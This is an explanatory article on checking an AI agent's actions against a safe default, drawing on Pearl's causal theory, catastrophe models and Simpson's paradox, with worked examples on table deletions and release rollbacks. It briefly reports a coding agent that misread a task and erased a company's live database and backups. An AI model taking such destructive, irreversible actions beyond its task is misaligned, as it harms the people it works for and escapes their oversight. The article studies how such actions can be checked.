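# Comparing an AI agent's action with a safe default: interventions, counterfactuals and event frequencies

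## What is compared when an agent's action is set against a safe default?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by operating other software, such as by querying databases, sending emails, issuing refunds or changing server settings. Some of these actions change things outside the agent in ways it cannot always undo, so companies may check such actions before the agent takes them. One kind of check compares the action with a more cautious alternative, such as writing up a proposal for a person to decide on, and estimates how much worse things may turn out if the agent goes ahead.

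Two bodies of theory are relevant to that estimate. Since the 1990s, the computer scientist Judea Pearl has developed a mathematical theory of causation in which an action is an intervention that sets some part of the world to a chosen value. Insurers use catastrophe models, which simulate how often damaging events occur and what they cost over a year. In May 2026 Hao-Hsuan Chen, of the Department of Risk Management and Insurance at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, placed the comparison with a safe default closer to Pearl's theory than to the insurers' models. Whether that is right depends on exactly what is being compared.

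### An operations agent with two tasks

An agent that manages a company's servers and databases might find a database table that no program seems to have read for months. It could delete the table and its contents. The agent might also find that a faulty new release of the company's website is making pages load slowly, and it could roll the site back to the previous version. The company has set the same default for both tasks, which is that the agent records what it proposes to do and an engineer decides.

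Recording the proposal seems the more careful choice for the table. Keeping the table another day does little harm, and it gives the engineer a chance to notice if a quarterly report still uses it. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) tested agents on a similar task, in which a table appears unused but other things depend on it. A real deletion at the company PocketOS in April 2026 illustrates how much damage such a mistake could do. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a coding agent misread a routine task and erased the firm's live database and all its backups. The outage lasted 30 hours.

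The faulty release is different because the harm continues while the proposal waits. *Fix It Before They Feel It*, a post by a Microsoft employee (saziz_msft, 2025), describes a demonstration in which the presenters deliberately released slow code to a live website. Response times rose from about 50 to about 1,500 milliseconds, and an alert went off about four minutes later. The agent rolled the release back within seconds of the alert, without asking anyone, and normal service returned about half a minute after that. The fault was staged and had a known remedy, so the demonstration is evidence of the agent's speed but gives little indication of how often automatic rollbacks go wrong.

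Microsoft's *Run modes*, part of the documentation for the same product, describes both courses. In "Review" mode, the agent proposes an action and an administrator approves or denies it, while in "Autonomous" mode the agent acts at once and reports afterwards. A newly created agent starts in Review, but plans for responding to incidents start in Autonomous. The documentation nevertheless recommends Review for incidents in production, where real users are waiting.

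### Action, default and loss

Here, an action is a step by an agent that changes something outside the agent. Chen's (2026) *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* gives a stricter definition for use in contracts. The step must change something on an agreed list of external things, such as financial ledgers, databases, messages to third parties or production systems, and the agent must be unable to reverse the change freely and at once on its own. Sending an email counts as an action, but a model's internal reasoning does not. Microsoft's approval buttons, however, cover only infrastructure operations and let emails through.

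Chen defines the safe default as the least externally committing action that still preserves the intent of the original. Examples are saving a draft instead of sending an email, holding a payment for approval instead of paying an invoice, and writing a log entry instead of dropping a table. The contract fixes the default beforehand so that an operator cannot look at the price of an action and then pick whichever default makes it seem cheap. "Safe" refers to how little the default commits anyone to, so the default may still lead to a larger loss than the original action, as it might in the case of the faulty release.

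Loss means the total cost by the end of the period considered, including the cost of delay or refusal. In a simulation of customer refunds, Chen counted a loss for wrongly refusing a legitimate refund as well as for wrongly paying one, because a check would otherwise score best by blocking everything.

Nobody knows in advance how much loss the agent's action or the safe default will cause. At best, one has a probability distribution, which gives the possible losses and the probability of each. The expected loss is the average of these losses, weighted by probability.

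Suppose that of 100 tables that look unused, two still feed something important, and dropping either costs $50,000. Recording the proposal instead costs $20 of an engineer's time, and the engineer always spots those two tables. Suppose also that the faulty release costs $200 a minute. If the agent rolls back itself, it has a 95% chance of restoring the old version in one minute. There is a 5% chance that the old version cannot read data written by the new one, in which case the loss is $10,000. If the agent only records its proposal, an engineer sees it after 29 minutes and takes one more minute to check the data and roll back safely.

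| Task | Possible losses if the agent acts | Expected loss if the agent acts | Expected loss under the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the table | $0 (98%) or $50,000 (2%) | $1,000 | $20 |
| Roll back the release | $200 (95%) or $10,000 (5%) | $690 | $6,000 |

On these figures, dropping the table is $980 worse than recording the proposal, and rolling back is $5,310 better. Both results depend heavily on what the engineer does after the agent takes the default, so the comparison has to include the engineer's response. If the engineer answered within two minutes, the cost of the default would fall to $600, and waiting would be slightly better than rolling back. If the engineer approves every proposal unread, recording the proposal doesn't protect the table, because it gets dropped anyway.

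The averages also don't show that dropping the table is $20 cheaper in 98 cases out of 100. The whole argument for caution depends on the other two. How much weight those two get depends on the risk measure, a rule that turns a distribution of losses into one number. The simplest risk measure is the expected loss. Chen's price for an action, which he calls the toll, is the difference between two such numbers.

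### Three questions about the same deletion

People who ask how risky it is to let an agent drop tables may have any of three things in mind.

They may want to know how often such losses occur in a year and what they add up to. The event frequency is the number of times that a type of damaging event occurs in a stated period or number of cases. If the company's agents drop 400 such tables a year, the figures above imply eight damaging drops and an expected yearly loss of $400,000. Insurers need numbers like these to set premiums, and catastrophe models produce them on a large scale. *Catastrophe Models Property*, from the NAIC, the association of US insurance regulators, explains that these models give each simulated event an annual probability, called its event rate, and combine the losses from all events into a distribution. Such models began with extreme weather and now also cover cyber-attacks.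 However, Lopez, Denuit and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Risk*, complain of a lack of public data on cyber-attacks and describe the industry's fear of a "cyber hurricane" that strikes a large part of an insurer's portfolio at once.

A yearly figure of this kind does not include a default. From the eight damaging drops, the company can work out what it lost by letting its agents act, but not what it would have lost if they had recorded all 400 proposals instead. That second loss is $8,000 on the invented figures, and calculating it requires knowing what engineers do with proposals, which is not in a record of damaging deletions.

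Someone deciding about one table this afternoon needs to know how the distribution of losses changes if the agent drops it instead of recording the proposal. The table, the moment and the available knowledge are the same on both sides, and only the agent's step differs. This is a question about intervention in Pearl's sense. His note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* sorts causal questions into association, intervention and counterfactuals, or seeing, doing and imagining. Association is what one can learn by watching, for example that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Intervention is about what happens if one changes something, such as doubling a shop's prices. Pearl argues that sales records alone cannot settle that, because customers may behave differently under the new prices. A controlled experiment can show how they respond. Records of past deletions are a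 weak guide to the next one for a similar reason, since neither agents nor their supervisors pick tables at random.

The remaining question arises after the event. Suppose the agent dropped the table and the payroll run failed the next morning. Would the company have suffered this loss if the agent had recorded its proposal instead? We now know that this table was one of the two that mattered, which nobody knew the day before. Assuming an engineer would have caught the problem, the default would have cost $20 instead of $50,000. It would therefore have saved $49,980 in this case, whereas its expected saving before the event was $980. Both figures are correct, because the first takes into account that this table mattered and the second was calculated without that knowledge.

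This is what Pearl calls a counterfactual. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes such questions as being about what would have happened under some intervention, given that something else in fact occurred. That last condition separates them from questions about intervention. Experiments are not enough to answer them, because a patient who has taken a drug cannot live through the same weeks again without it. Courts still ask such questions routinely. According to *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a defendant in a civil case caused an injury if it would more likely than not have been absent but for the defendant's action. The dispute over PocketOS raises a similar question. The AI Incident Database lists press coverage in which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, complains of "systemic failures" at providers of AI and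 digital services. Apportioning the blame requires asking, among other things, whether the data would have survived if the agent had stopped to ask, which depends on how a particular person would have read the agent's request.

Bareinboim and colleagues also prove that information from one of Pearl's levels is almost always insufficient to answer questions at the higher levels. A company could run a flawless experiment in which agents are randomly assigned to drop some tables and only record proposals for others, and it could estimate the $980 accurately. It might still be unable to say what would have happened to one particular table.

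Yearly frequencies fit only loosely into Pearl's lowest level, association. A count of past incidents belongs there, but a catastrophe model also includes a component that, as NAIC describes it, calculates damage from the intensity of an event and the construction of the building. That is causal knowledge by any ordinary standard. The difference from interventions and counterfactuals is in how the model is used. Users usually want to estimate the yearly loss on a given set of insured properties, not compare it with the loss under an alternative action.

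### Where the contrast comes from

Chen's claim appears in the survey of earlier work in *Insuring Every Action*. The paper proposes a software layer between an agent and its tools that prices each action before it runs and allows it only if enough capital remains in reserve. Chen first distinguishes the proposal from cyber insurance by noting that it deals with a single tool call rather than an annual total. Chen then describes the comparison with a safe default, in one sentence, as "closer to the interventional reasoning" of Pearl than to the event-frequency modelling of cyber catastrophes.

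The paper does not develop that sentence into an argument, and none of its experiments test it. The surrounding paragraph cites a review of research on cyber insurance, a textbook on financial risk and Pearl's book *Causality*, but no catastrophe model. This is a common and acceptable way to place a paper among related work, but a reader should not take the sentence for a finding. Chen's companion paper develops the part about Pearl further. It defines the toll through the losses that follow when the action, or the default, is forced at a given moment, and it cites Pearl for the underlying interventional model. It adds little about insurers, mentioning work on catastrophe pricing and again distinguishing a single action from an annual policy.

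Two independent distinctions are conflated here: whether the unit is a single action or a year, and whether the question is about a comparison of two courses of action or the rate of an event. A company may ask how its losses over the next year would change if it let its agents drop tables without approval, which is a question about an intervention with a year as its unit. It may also count how many deletions in a thousand go wrong, which is a frequency with a single action as its unit. The argument for Chen's claim therefore has to come from the comparison itself, not from the fact that agents act one step at a time.

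Chen calls the comparison "counterfactual" in the same sentence that likens it to interventional reasoning, but in Pearl's terms counterfactuals and interventions belong to different levels of causal reasoning. A check that runs before the agent has dropped anything compares two interventions, because there is no outcome yet to look back on.

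## How does a catastrophe model turn event frequencies into risk?

Insurers used to estimate the cost of disasters by averaging the losses of past years. That works badly when the worst events are rare, because even a 20-year average may not include one. NAIC traces the industry's adoption of catastrophe models to Hurricane Andrew, which caused $20 billion in insured losses in 1992 and made several insurers insolvent. Specialist firms, known as vendors, build many of these models and license them to insurers.

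### From a simulated storm to an insured loss

A catastrophe model starts from an event set, a list of possible events with a yearly rate for each. Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology*, part of the documentation for an open-source modelling platform, describes how developers build one for windstorms. They often simulate 10,000 years of storms under current conditions, so each simulated year is effectively a possible version of next year. They may then merge nearly identical storms and add up their probabilities. If 200 very similar storms appear in the 10,000 years, developers can keep one of them with a rate of 0.02 a year.

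For each storm, the model calculates a footprint, which gives the storm's intensity at every point on a grid. Intensity might mean the strongest three-second gust. To find it, the model moves the storm forward in steps of perhaps 15 minutes and allows for hills and the roughness of the ground.

The user then enters the exposed assets. According to the Lloyd's Market Association's *Catastrophe Modelling Guidance for Non-Catastrophe Modellers* (2013), the two essential facts about a building are its location and its insured value. When other details are missing, such as construction type, models usually fill them in with estimates, and the results don't show the added uncertainty.

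A vulnerability curve converts the gust speed at each building into a mean damage ratio, the average share of the building's value destroyed at that speed. The curves often come from engineering studies or past damage. The same wind can damage neighbouring buildings very differently, so the model also uses a probability distribution around the average. To get the overall probability of a given level of damage, it multiplies the probability of each wind speed by the probability of that damage at that speed, then adds up the results.

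The last step applies the insurance terms. Suppose an insurer covers warehouses worth $40 million in total. For each storm, the owner pays the first $200,000 of damage and the insurer pays the rest, up to $20 million. The event set contains three storms.

| Event | Yearly rate | Mean damage ratio | Damage | Insured loss | Rate × insured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate storm | 0.02 | 3% | $1.2 million | $1 million | $20,000 |
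| Strong storm | 0.01 | 13% | $5.2 million | $5 million | $50,000 |
| Extreme storm | 0.005 | 60% | $24 million | $20 million | $100,000 |

The events and their insured losses make up the event loss table, from which the insurer calculates everything else.

The example takes a shortcut by applying the insurance terms to the average damage. Suppose the moderate storm does no damage half the time and destroys 6% of the value the other half. The average damage is still 3%, but the insurer now pays either nothing or $2.2 million, which averages $1.1 million instead of $1 million. The Oasis software avoids this error by drawing many random damage ratios from the distribution and calculating the loss for each.

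### Average annual loss and exceedance curves

The last column of the table adds up to the average annual loss, $170,000. In general, this is the sum of each event's yearly rate multiplied by its loss. It is the expected loss per year, and it need not resemble the loss in any actual year. In the example, about 96.6% of years have no storm, and the smallest loss in a year with a storm is $1 million. Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) puts the worldwide average annual insured property loss from natural catastrophes at $171 billion. Verisk, which builds such models, regards a year with losses below that figure as good luck rather than a sign that the risk has fallen.

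An insurer also needs to know how likely a very bad year is. The occurrence exceedance probability is the chance that at least one event in a year causes a loss of a given size or more. The aggregate exceedance probability is the chance that the year's losses add up to that size or more. Plotting either probability against loss size gives an exceedance curve.

Calculating these probabilities requires an assumption about how events arrive. A simple one is a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently and at constant rates. The chance of at least one event in a year is then 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is the combined yearly rate of the relevant events. Strong and extreme storms can both cause a single loss of $5 million or more, so λ for such a loss is 0.015 and the probability is about 1.5%. For a single loss of $20 million, the probability is about 0.5%.

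The aggregate probability is slightly higher than the single-event probability for some amounts. Only the extreme storm can cause a loss of at least $6 million by itself, but a strong and a moderate storm in the same year would together cost $6 million, and two strong storms would cost $10 million. The chance that a year's losses total at least $6 million is therefore 0.52%, compared with 0.50% for a single event of that size.

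The gap is much wider when losses are small and frequent. In the earlier example of 400 table deletions a year, each damaging deletion cost $50,000, so none could cost $200,000 on its own. But if the damaging deletions are independent, the chance that their losses total at least $200,000 over the year is about 96%.

Insurers usually express these probabilities as return periods. A loss with a yearly exceedance probability of 0.5% has a return period of 200 years and is called the 1-in-200-year loss. The chance of at least one year with a loss that large in any ten is about 5%. Estimates at long return periods can also be unstable. In the storm example, the largest single loss is $5 million at a return period of 190 years and $20 million at 201 years, because no event causes a loss between those amounts. Real event sets are much larger, but the Lloyd's Market Association warns of similar jumps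 in the tail, where there are few simulated events.

Wilkins's *Do Actuaries Dream of Cyber Cats?*, a paper from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, gives a typical use for each measure. Insurers use average annual loss to help price ordinary policies. The occurrence curve helps to price reinsurance (the cover that insurers buy for themselves) that pays out for single large events. The aggregate curve helps to set how much capital an insurer must hold, and regulators often choose a level near 1 in 200. Average annual losses from different hazards can be added together, but 1-in-200-year losses can't, because the worst year for European windstorms is unlikely to also be the worst year for Japanese earthquakes.

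### Where cyber models get their rates

Setting yearly rates takes judgement even for hurricanes, whose records go back to about 1850. The Lloyd's guide describes one vendor that used only past years when the Atlantic was warm, as it was at the time, and another that weighted several academic forecasts by how well they fitted the previous five years.

Cyber-attacks have a much shorter history. Johansmeyer (2024), in *How Cyber Model Vendors See Their Role in Closing the Cyber Insurance Protection Gap*, counts sixteen major events since 1999, with total economic losses of about $260 billion, adjusted for inflation. None had a meaningful effect on the insurance industry as a whole. Johansmeyer also interviewed five people who worked or had worked for firms that model cyber risk, and all five mentioned the lack of relevant past events. Several complained that insurers don't share their claims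 data.

A short record reveals little about the rate of a rare event. If an extreme event has a true rate of 0.005 a year, the chance of 25 years without one is 88%. If the rate is 0.02, four times as high, the chance is still 61%. Twenty-five years without an extreme event are therefore only weak evidence for the lower rate, yet in the storm example the higher rate for the extreme storm would raise the average annual loss from $170,000 to $470,000.

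The Geneva Association (2023), a research body funded by insurers, describes several ways to fill the gap. Actuaries can fit statistical distributions to ordinary claims, accounting for a company's size, industry and security, and then extrapolate to losses larger than any so far. The results can be fragile, and in some studies the fitted distribution has no finite average. Other researchers borrow from epidemiology and simulate how malware spreads between companies. This can improve estimates of how often companies suffer losses together, but reliable contagion rates are hard to find.

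The main vendors rely mostly on scenarios and expert judgement. Experts describe an event, such as the failure of a large cloud provider, and estimate its probability and impact. They may treat all failures of that provider as one family of events, whatever the cause. *Ransomware still dominates, but systemic events are harder to model*, an article in Insurance Business, reports a survey of such opinions by the reinsurer Munich Re. Respondents expected widespread outages at major cloud providers to last from several hours to a few days, and saw a limited chance of longer ones. A model can use numbers from such answers, but they are opinions about events that have hardly ever happened.

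Unlike hurricanes, attackers also change their methods in response to defences. *Behind the Firewall* (2025), a study by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, describes how better security led criminals to steal data as well as lock it. Victims reported stolen or compromised data in more than 90% of ransomware incidents in the third quarter of 2023. Vendors had to revise their estimates of how many companies an attack would reach and how much damage it would do to each. A rate estimated from older attacks may therefore be out of date even if those attacks were counted correctly.

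### How far the models disagree

In 2023, Guy Carpenter compared three vendors' estimates of the 1-in-200-year cyber loss for the whole insurance industry. The estimates ranged from $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion. *Behind the Firewall* repeated the comparison with newer versions of the same models and found a range of $20.1 billion to $45.6 billion. It appears to be the latest published comparison of several vendors.

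| Vendor | 1-in-50-year loss, 2023 study | 1-in-50-year loss, 2025 study | 1-in-200-year loss, 2023 study | 1-in-200-year loss, 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberCube | $24 billion | $24.9 billion | $33 billion | $45.6 billion |
| Cyence | $10 billion | $9.3 billion | $26 billion | $24.1 billion |
| Moody's | $6 billion | $6.7 billion | $16 billion | $20.1 billion |

Guy Carpenter attributes the increase to larger insured amounts and changes in the models. It describes the rise as general, although Cyence's figures fell slightly. In both studies, the highest estimate of the 1-in-200-year loss is a little over twice the lowest. For the 1-in-50-year loss, it is almost four times the lowest, so the estimates also differ widely for less rare events.

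The differences come mainly from how many companies the vendors expect one event to hit, and partly from how often they expect events to occur. The models differ most clearly on cloud failures. In CyberCube's model, catastrophic cloud failures cause losses comparable to those from malware, while the Moody's model gives them much less weight. Data about the insured companies also matters. In Guy Carpenter's *Refocusing the Lens* (2024), company revenue was the main driver of divergence between models, more so for extreme losses than for average ones.

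A specialist quoted in Carrier Management (2025) thought that the models had converged on the size of losses and, more importantly, on malware as the largest source of extreme losses, followed by cloud failures. The three vendors in Guy Carpenter's study broadly agree on that ranking. But agreement on the size of losses would be weak evidence of accuracy, because models adjusted towards the same opinions will converge even if those opinions are wrong. The Geneva Association notes that one vendor calibrates its results with a panel of market experts, and that another attributed changes in its extreme losses to market sentiment.

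Newer figures come from single models, so they cannot show whether the vendors have moved closer together. Howden Re's *Cygenesis* (2026) used a later version of CyberCube's model to estimate that cyber insurers should expect a year as bad, relative to their premiums, as 2005 (Hurricane Katrina) or 2017 (Hurricane Harvey) was for US property insurers once every 10 to 18 years. Actual cyber catastrophe losses have so far stayed well below the level of such a year. This is only slight evidence that the model is too pessimistic, because if such years come once in 14 on average, a decade without one has a probability of about 49%.

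Losses are hard to estimate even for recent events. Willard (2026) reports in *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments* that, after a Microsoft 365 outage in late 2026, the investment firm Euler ILS projected an insured loss of between $100 million and $1 billion, a tenfold range. Both figures are far too small to test any vendor's estimate of a 1-in-200-year loss.

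### Mechanisms in the models

A catastrophe model's results depend heavily on event frequencies, but records of extreme losses are too sparse to use alone. The windstorm model therefore simulates physical processes, an approach Oasis LMF describes as working up "from scientific first principles".

Cyber models vary more in this respect. Some vendors use standard statistics for the frequency of attacks, while others simulate each stage of an attack, from breaching the company's defences to causing the loss. A joint white paper by Beazley, Munich Re and Gallagher Re follows the paths that attackers could take and considers how well security controls would work. According to Munich Re, the paper found that self-propagating malware and attacks through widely used software threatened insurers most. A targeted attack could do great economic harm but would reach too few companies to cause insured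 losses on the same scale.

Recovery time and policy wording also affect the insured loss, so the number of machines affected can be a poor guide to it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed more than eight million Windows machines. Guy Carpenter reports that 90% of systems were working again within 12 hours. Many policies pay for lost business only after a waiting period of about that length, so insurers paid less than they had first feared.

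A model that includes mechanisms may still lack the right ones. Evans (2026), in *Earthquake models fail to factor in events driving two-thirds of recent industry losses*, reports a complaint by the insurer MS Amlin that the models leave out "supershear" earthquakes, in which the rupture travels faster than the shear waves it produces. Moody's acknowledges that cyber models omit some attacks that hit very few companies but harm each of them severely. Modeling of losses caused by AI is at an earlier stage. CyberCube has proposed six families of events, and Hinton (2026), in *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*, describes a grid that sets them against eleven types of insurance policy. CyberCube left every square blank for insurers to fill in, because the entries depend on each insurer's own policies.

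Insurers usually run these models on a portfolio over a year, whereas Chen compares one action with its safe default. Underwriters also run the models on single buildings, but the Lloyd's Market Association warns against going into too much detail. It compares this to using a climate model, which may predict world temperatures over decades well, to find out the weather at your house on your birthday. Similarly, a loss curve for all of a company's agents over a year would be little help in deciding whether to drop one particular table.

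Insurers can also change an input and run the model again, for example to see what stronger roofs would save. Stronger roofs reduce the damage but don't change how often storms occur. With AI agents, the company's own decisions change the event rate. In the table example, the company would put eight damaging deletions a year into its event set. If it told the agents to record proposed deletions instead of carrying them out, and engineers caught every mistake, the true rate would fall to zero. A model that still used the old rate would show the same average annual loss.

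## Why can past loss rates mislead about what an action will do?

Past loss rates can mislead because, as with the table deletions, the agent didn't choose its actions at random. Suppose it tends to roll back when the servers are already struggling. Outages may then follow rollbacks more often than they follow recorded proposals, making it look safer to record a proposal, even if every rollback made an outage less likely.

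### A log that ranks two actions the wrong way round

Suppose a firm runs operations agents for many customers and has logged 10,000 faulty releases. Each time, the agent either rolled the website back or took the default and recorded a proposal for an engineer. Some cases ended in an outage. Assume every outage causes the same loss, so only the frequency of outages matters. The servers were stressed (close to capacity) in 2,000 cases when the agent made its choice, and healthy in the other 8,000.

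| Servers | Rollbacks | Outages after a rollback | Defaults | Outages after a default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stressed | 1,800 | 180 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Healthy | 800 | 8 (1%) | 7,200 | 144 (2%) |
| Total | 2,600 | 188 (7.2%) | 7,400 | 184 (2.5%) |

Overall, outages followed 7.2% of rollbacks and 2.5% of defaults. But within each group, stressed servers and healthy servers, the outage rate after a rollback was half the rate after a default.

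The totals mislead because they mix the two conditions in different proportions. About 69% of the rollbacks took place on stressed servers, where outages are common whatever the agent does, compared with only 3% of the defaults. A fair comparison uses the same mix for both actions. Since 20% of all cases involved stressed servers, rolling back every time would give an outage rate of 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%. Taking the default every time would give 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%.

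A manager who relied on the totals might ban rollbacks. The log contains 372 outages, but the firm should expect 560 in the next 10,000 cases after a ban, or 280 if the agent rolled back every time. These forecasts assume that the condition of the servers is the only confounder, meaning the only circumstance that influenced both the agent's choice and the outcome.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and it occurs in real data. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) retells a comparison of two treatments for kidney stones. A less invasive procedure succeeded in 83% of 350 patients, and open surgery succeeded in 78% of another 350. Yet surgery did better for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had mostly given the less invasive procedure to patients with small stones, who were less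 seriously ill. If both treatments had been given to the same mix of patients, the success rates would have been about 83% for surgery and 78% for the less invasive procedure.

The same researchers found a reversal in the software that places advertisements on Microsoft's Bing search engine. In a sample of 4,000 result pages from three hours of searches, people clicked on the second advertisement 7.5% of the time when the software had rated the top one as likely to attract clicks, and 6.2% of the time when it hadn't. The difference probably arose because people who want to buy something click more on every advertisement, not because a popular advertisement helps the one below it. When the researchers compared only pages with similar click forecasts for the second advertisement, people clicked on it slightly less often when the top one was popular: 4.8% against 5.1% where the forecast was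 low, and 15.6% against 18.1% where it was high. They don't fully trust this result either, since unknown confounders could reverse it again.

### Replacing the rule that picks the action

Pearl's theory describes the difference between the raw and adjusted figures with a structural causal model. Such a model lists the variables that matter and gives each one an equation, which determines it from its direct causes and some random influences. A minimal model of the log has three equations:

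- Z = f(random influences) gives the condition of the servers.
- A = g(Z, random influences) gives the agent's choice.
- L = h(Z, A, random influences) gives the loss, in this case whether an outage follows.

The random influences in the three equations are independent of each other. A firm can use such a model without knowing all its equations exactly. The Bing model that Bottou and colleagues describe has eight equations, and Bing's engineers knew six because they had written them. They did not know how users come to type a query or click on a result. Similarly, a firm that runs agents can read the code of its tools, but it has to learn from experience how customers and engineers react.

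We can predict the effect of rolling back by replacing the equation for A with "A = rollback" and keeping the equations for Z and L. Servers are stressed as often as before, and stressed servers respond to a rollback in the same way, but their condition no longer affects which action is taken. This replacement is the do-operator, written do(a). Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, calls it "minimally invasive" because it sets one variable and leaves all other relationships unchanged.

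Two formulas show what changes. The outage rate among cases in which the agent happened to take action a is

P(L | a) = Σ P(L | a, z) × P(z | a),

and the rate if something sets the action to a is

P(L | do(a)) = Σ P(L | a, z) × P(z).

In both formulas, Σ means the sum over the circumstances z, here stressed and healthy, and the outage rates within each circumstance, P(L | a, z), are the same. The raw figure weights these rates by how common each circumstance was among cases with that action (69% stressed for rollbacks), while the adjusted figure uses how common each was across all cases (20% stressed for either action).

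The second formula is valid only if z suffices for adjustment. Roughly, among cases with the same z, whatever else influenced the agent's choice between the two actions must have no separate connection with the loss. The log must also record the circumstances as they were before the action. If it recorded the servers' condition an hour after the action, some rollbacks would already have relieved the stress, and comparing only the servers that were still stressed would leave out part of the rollback's effect.

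A rate for all 10,000 cases helps a firm choose one rule for all of them. An automatic check that runs before each action has a narrower task, because it evaluates a rollback only when the agent has proposed one, and most of those proposals are for stressed servers. Chen therefore defines the toll at a particular history, meaning everything that has happened up to the action. The relevant comparison depends on how much of that history the check can use.

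| Cases in the comparison | Outage rate with a rollback | Outage rate with the default |
|---|---|---|
| Each action only where the agent chose it (raw totals) | 7.2% | 2.5% |
| All 10,000 cases | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| The 2,600 cases in which the agent chose a rollback | 7.2% | 14.5% |
| The 2,000 cases with stressed servers | 10% | 20% |

If the check's only information is that the agent has proposed a rollback, 7.2% is a good estimate of the outage rate from allowing it. Comparing that figure with 2.5% would be a mistake, because the 2.5% comes almost entirely from healthy servers. Had the agent taken the default in those 2,600 cases, the expected number of outages would have been 376 instead of 188.

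### When simple frequencies are enough

Raw frequencies would have given the right answer if the agent had chosen each action by coin toss. Suppose it had rolled back half of the stressed sites and half of the healthy ones. Its 5,000 rollbacks would have led to 100 + 40 = 140 outages, a rate of 2.8%, and its 5,000 defaults to 200 + 80 = 280 outages, a rate of 5.6%. These raw rates match the adjusted ones. A coin toss is independent of the servers' condition, so P(z | a) equals P(z) and the two formulas give the same result. It is also independent of every other confounder, including those nobody has thought of, which is why Bottou and colleagues call randomised experiments arguably the only correct solution.

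Experiments have drawbacks, however. For each one at Bing, engineers had to build the proposed change in full and then typically wait a couple of months for results. It was easy to divide users at random but harder to divide advertisers, because each auction involves several advertisers. In the rollback example, the randomised version has 420 outages, 48 more than the agent's usual practice, because it leaves half of the stressed sites waiting for an engineer.

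Without randomisation, past loss rates can still be enough to estimate an action's effect if the log records everything that influenced both the choice of action and the loss. One then compares loss rates within groups of similar cases and reweights them, as above. Each action must occur in every group, because otherwise some group has no loss rate for that action.

Even a complete log may contain few of the cases that matter most. The adjusted rate of 5.6% for the default depends heavily on the 200 cases in which the agent took the default on stressed servers, because they represent all 2,000 cases on stressed servers. They make up 3% of the defaults but contribute 4 of the 5.6 percentage points. Allowing only for chance, the true rate could plausibly be between about 4.5% and 6.7%. Bottou and colleagues warn that causal calculations often amplify estimation errors when they rely on situations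 that rarely occur in the data.

### What an agent's log may leave out

In medical records, the missing confounder may be something a doctor noticed but never wrote down. An agent built on a language model seems to avoid this problem because it can respond only to its input, which consists of its instructions, earlier messages and the results of its queries. If the log keeps all of that input, and any remaining variation comes from the model's random choice of words, then no unrecorded observation can have influenced what the agent proposed.

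The rule that decides whether a proposal goes ahead may be even better documented. Chen's software applies fixed rules to every proposal, so anyone with the records can reproduce its decisions. However, the capital left in reserve can become a confounder. If difficult days use up the reserve, the software will block more actions on those days, and blocked actions will be correlated with bad outcomes. An analyst can adjust for this because the records include the reserve.

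A complete record is still hard to use because few inputs are identical. The firm has to sort its cases into groups, such as stressed and healthy, and anything the grouping ignores may be a confounder, even though it is in the log. People may also intervene, for example when an engineer cancels a rollback after a phone call that no system records, or when a manager sends the most important customers' sites to a newer model that behaves differently.

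Suppose the agent started a rollback in 200 of the stressed cases without noticing that the new release had changed the database so that the old version could not read it. Engineers who knew about the change stopped half of these rollbacks and dealt with the problem themselves. The log lists those 100 cases as defaults and doesn't record the database change. The figures below add up to the same totals for stressed servers as before.

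| Stressed servers | Rollbacks | Outages after a rollback | Defaults | Outages after a default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database unchanged | 1,700 | 85 (5%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Database changed | 100 | 95 (95%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Total in the log | 1,800 | 180 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |

Rolling back in all 2,000 stressed cases would cause outages in 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14% of them, compared with 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12% for the default. In the log, however, the agent's rollbacks on stressed servers appear to halve the outage rate, partly because engineers had stopped some of the worst ones. Over all 10,000 cases, rolling back would still have a small advantage (3.6% against 4.0%), but a much smaller one than the adjusted figures suggested.

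No calculation on the original log could reveal this, because the log would look the same if the database had never changed. Somebody has to know that engineers sometimes step in, and has to ask them why. If the agent checked the database first and rolled back only where it was unchanged, the outage rate on stressed servers would fall to 7.5%, lower than under either fixed rule.

### Whether a tool call is an intervention

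Even with a perfect log, do(a) describes an idealised action that always sets one variable to a chosen value and affects everything else only through that variable. A real command to roll back a website may fail, and it may have other effects.

Heckerman and Shachter define both requirements exactly in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995). A decision is a direct intervention on a variable if it can change that variable and affects all others only through it. A direct intervention is atomic if its options are to do nothing or to set the variable, with certain success, to any one of its possible values. They criticize Pearl for treating atomic interventions as a basic notion that needs no definition, because they think one cannot tell whether an action qualifies without already knowing something about its effects.

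A doctor who recommends a drug intervenes directly on whether the patient takes it, if the recommendation affects recovery in no other way. The intervention is not atomic, because some patients ignore the advice and others might do the opposite. A small payment for taking the drug may also be a direct intervention, but a large one may not be, because the patient could spend it on better health care. Even giving the drug secretly is not a direct intervention if the drug works only as a placebo, because a patient who doesn't know about it gets no benefit.

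Recording a proposal resembles the doctor's recommendation, since what happens to the website still depends on the engineer. A rollback command is closer to giving the drug, but it can fail too. Pearl separates the two steps in a formula for an intervention I that affects an outcome Y only by changing X:

E(Y | do(I)) = Σ P(x | do(I)) × E(Y | do(x)).

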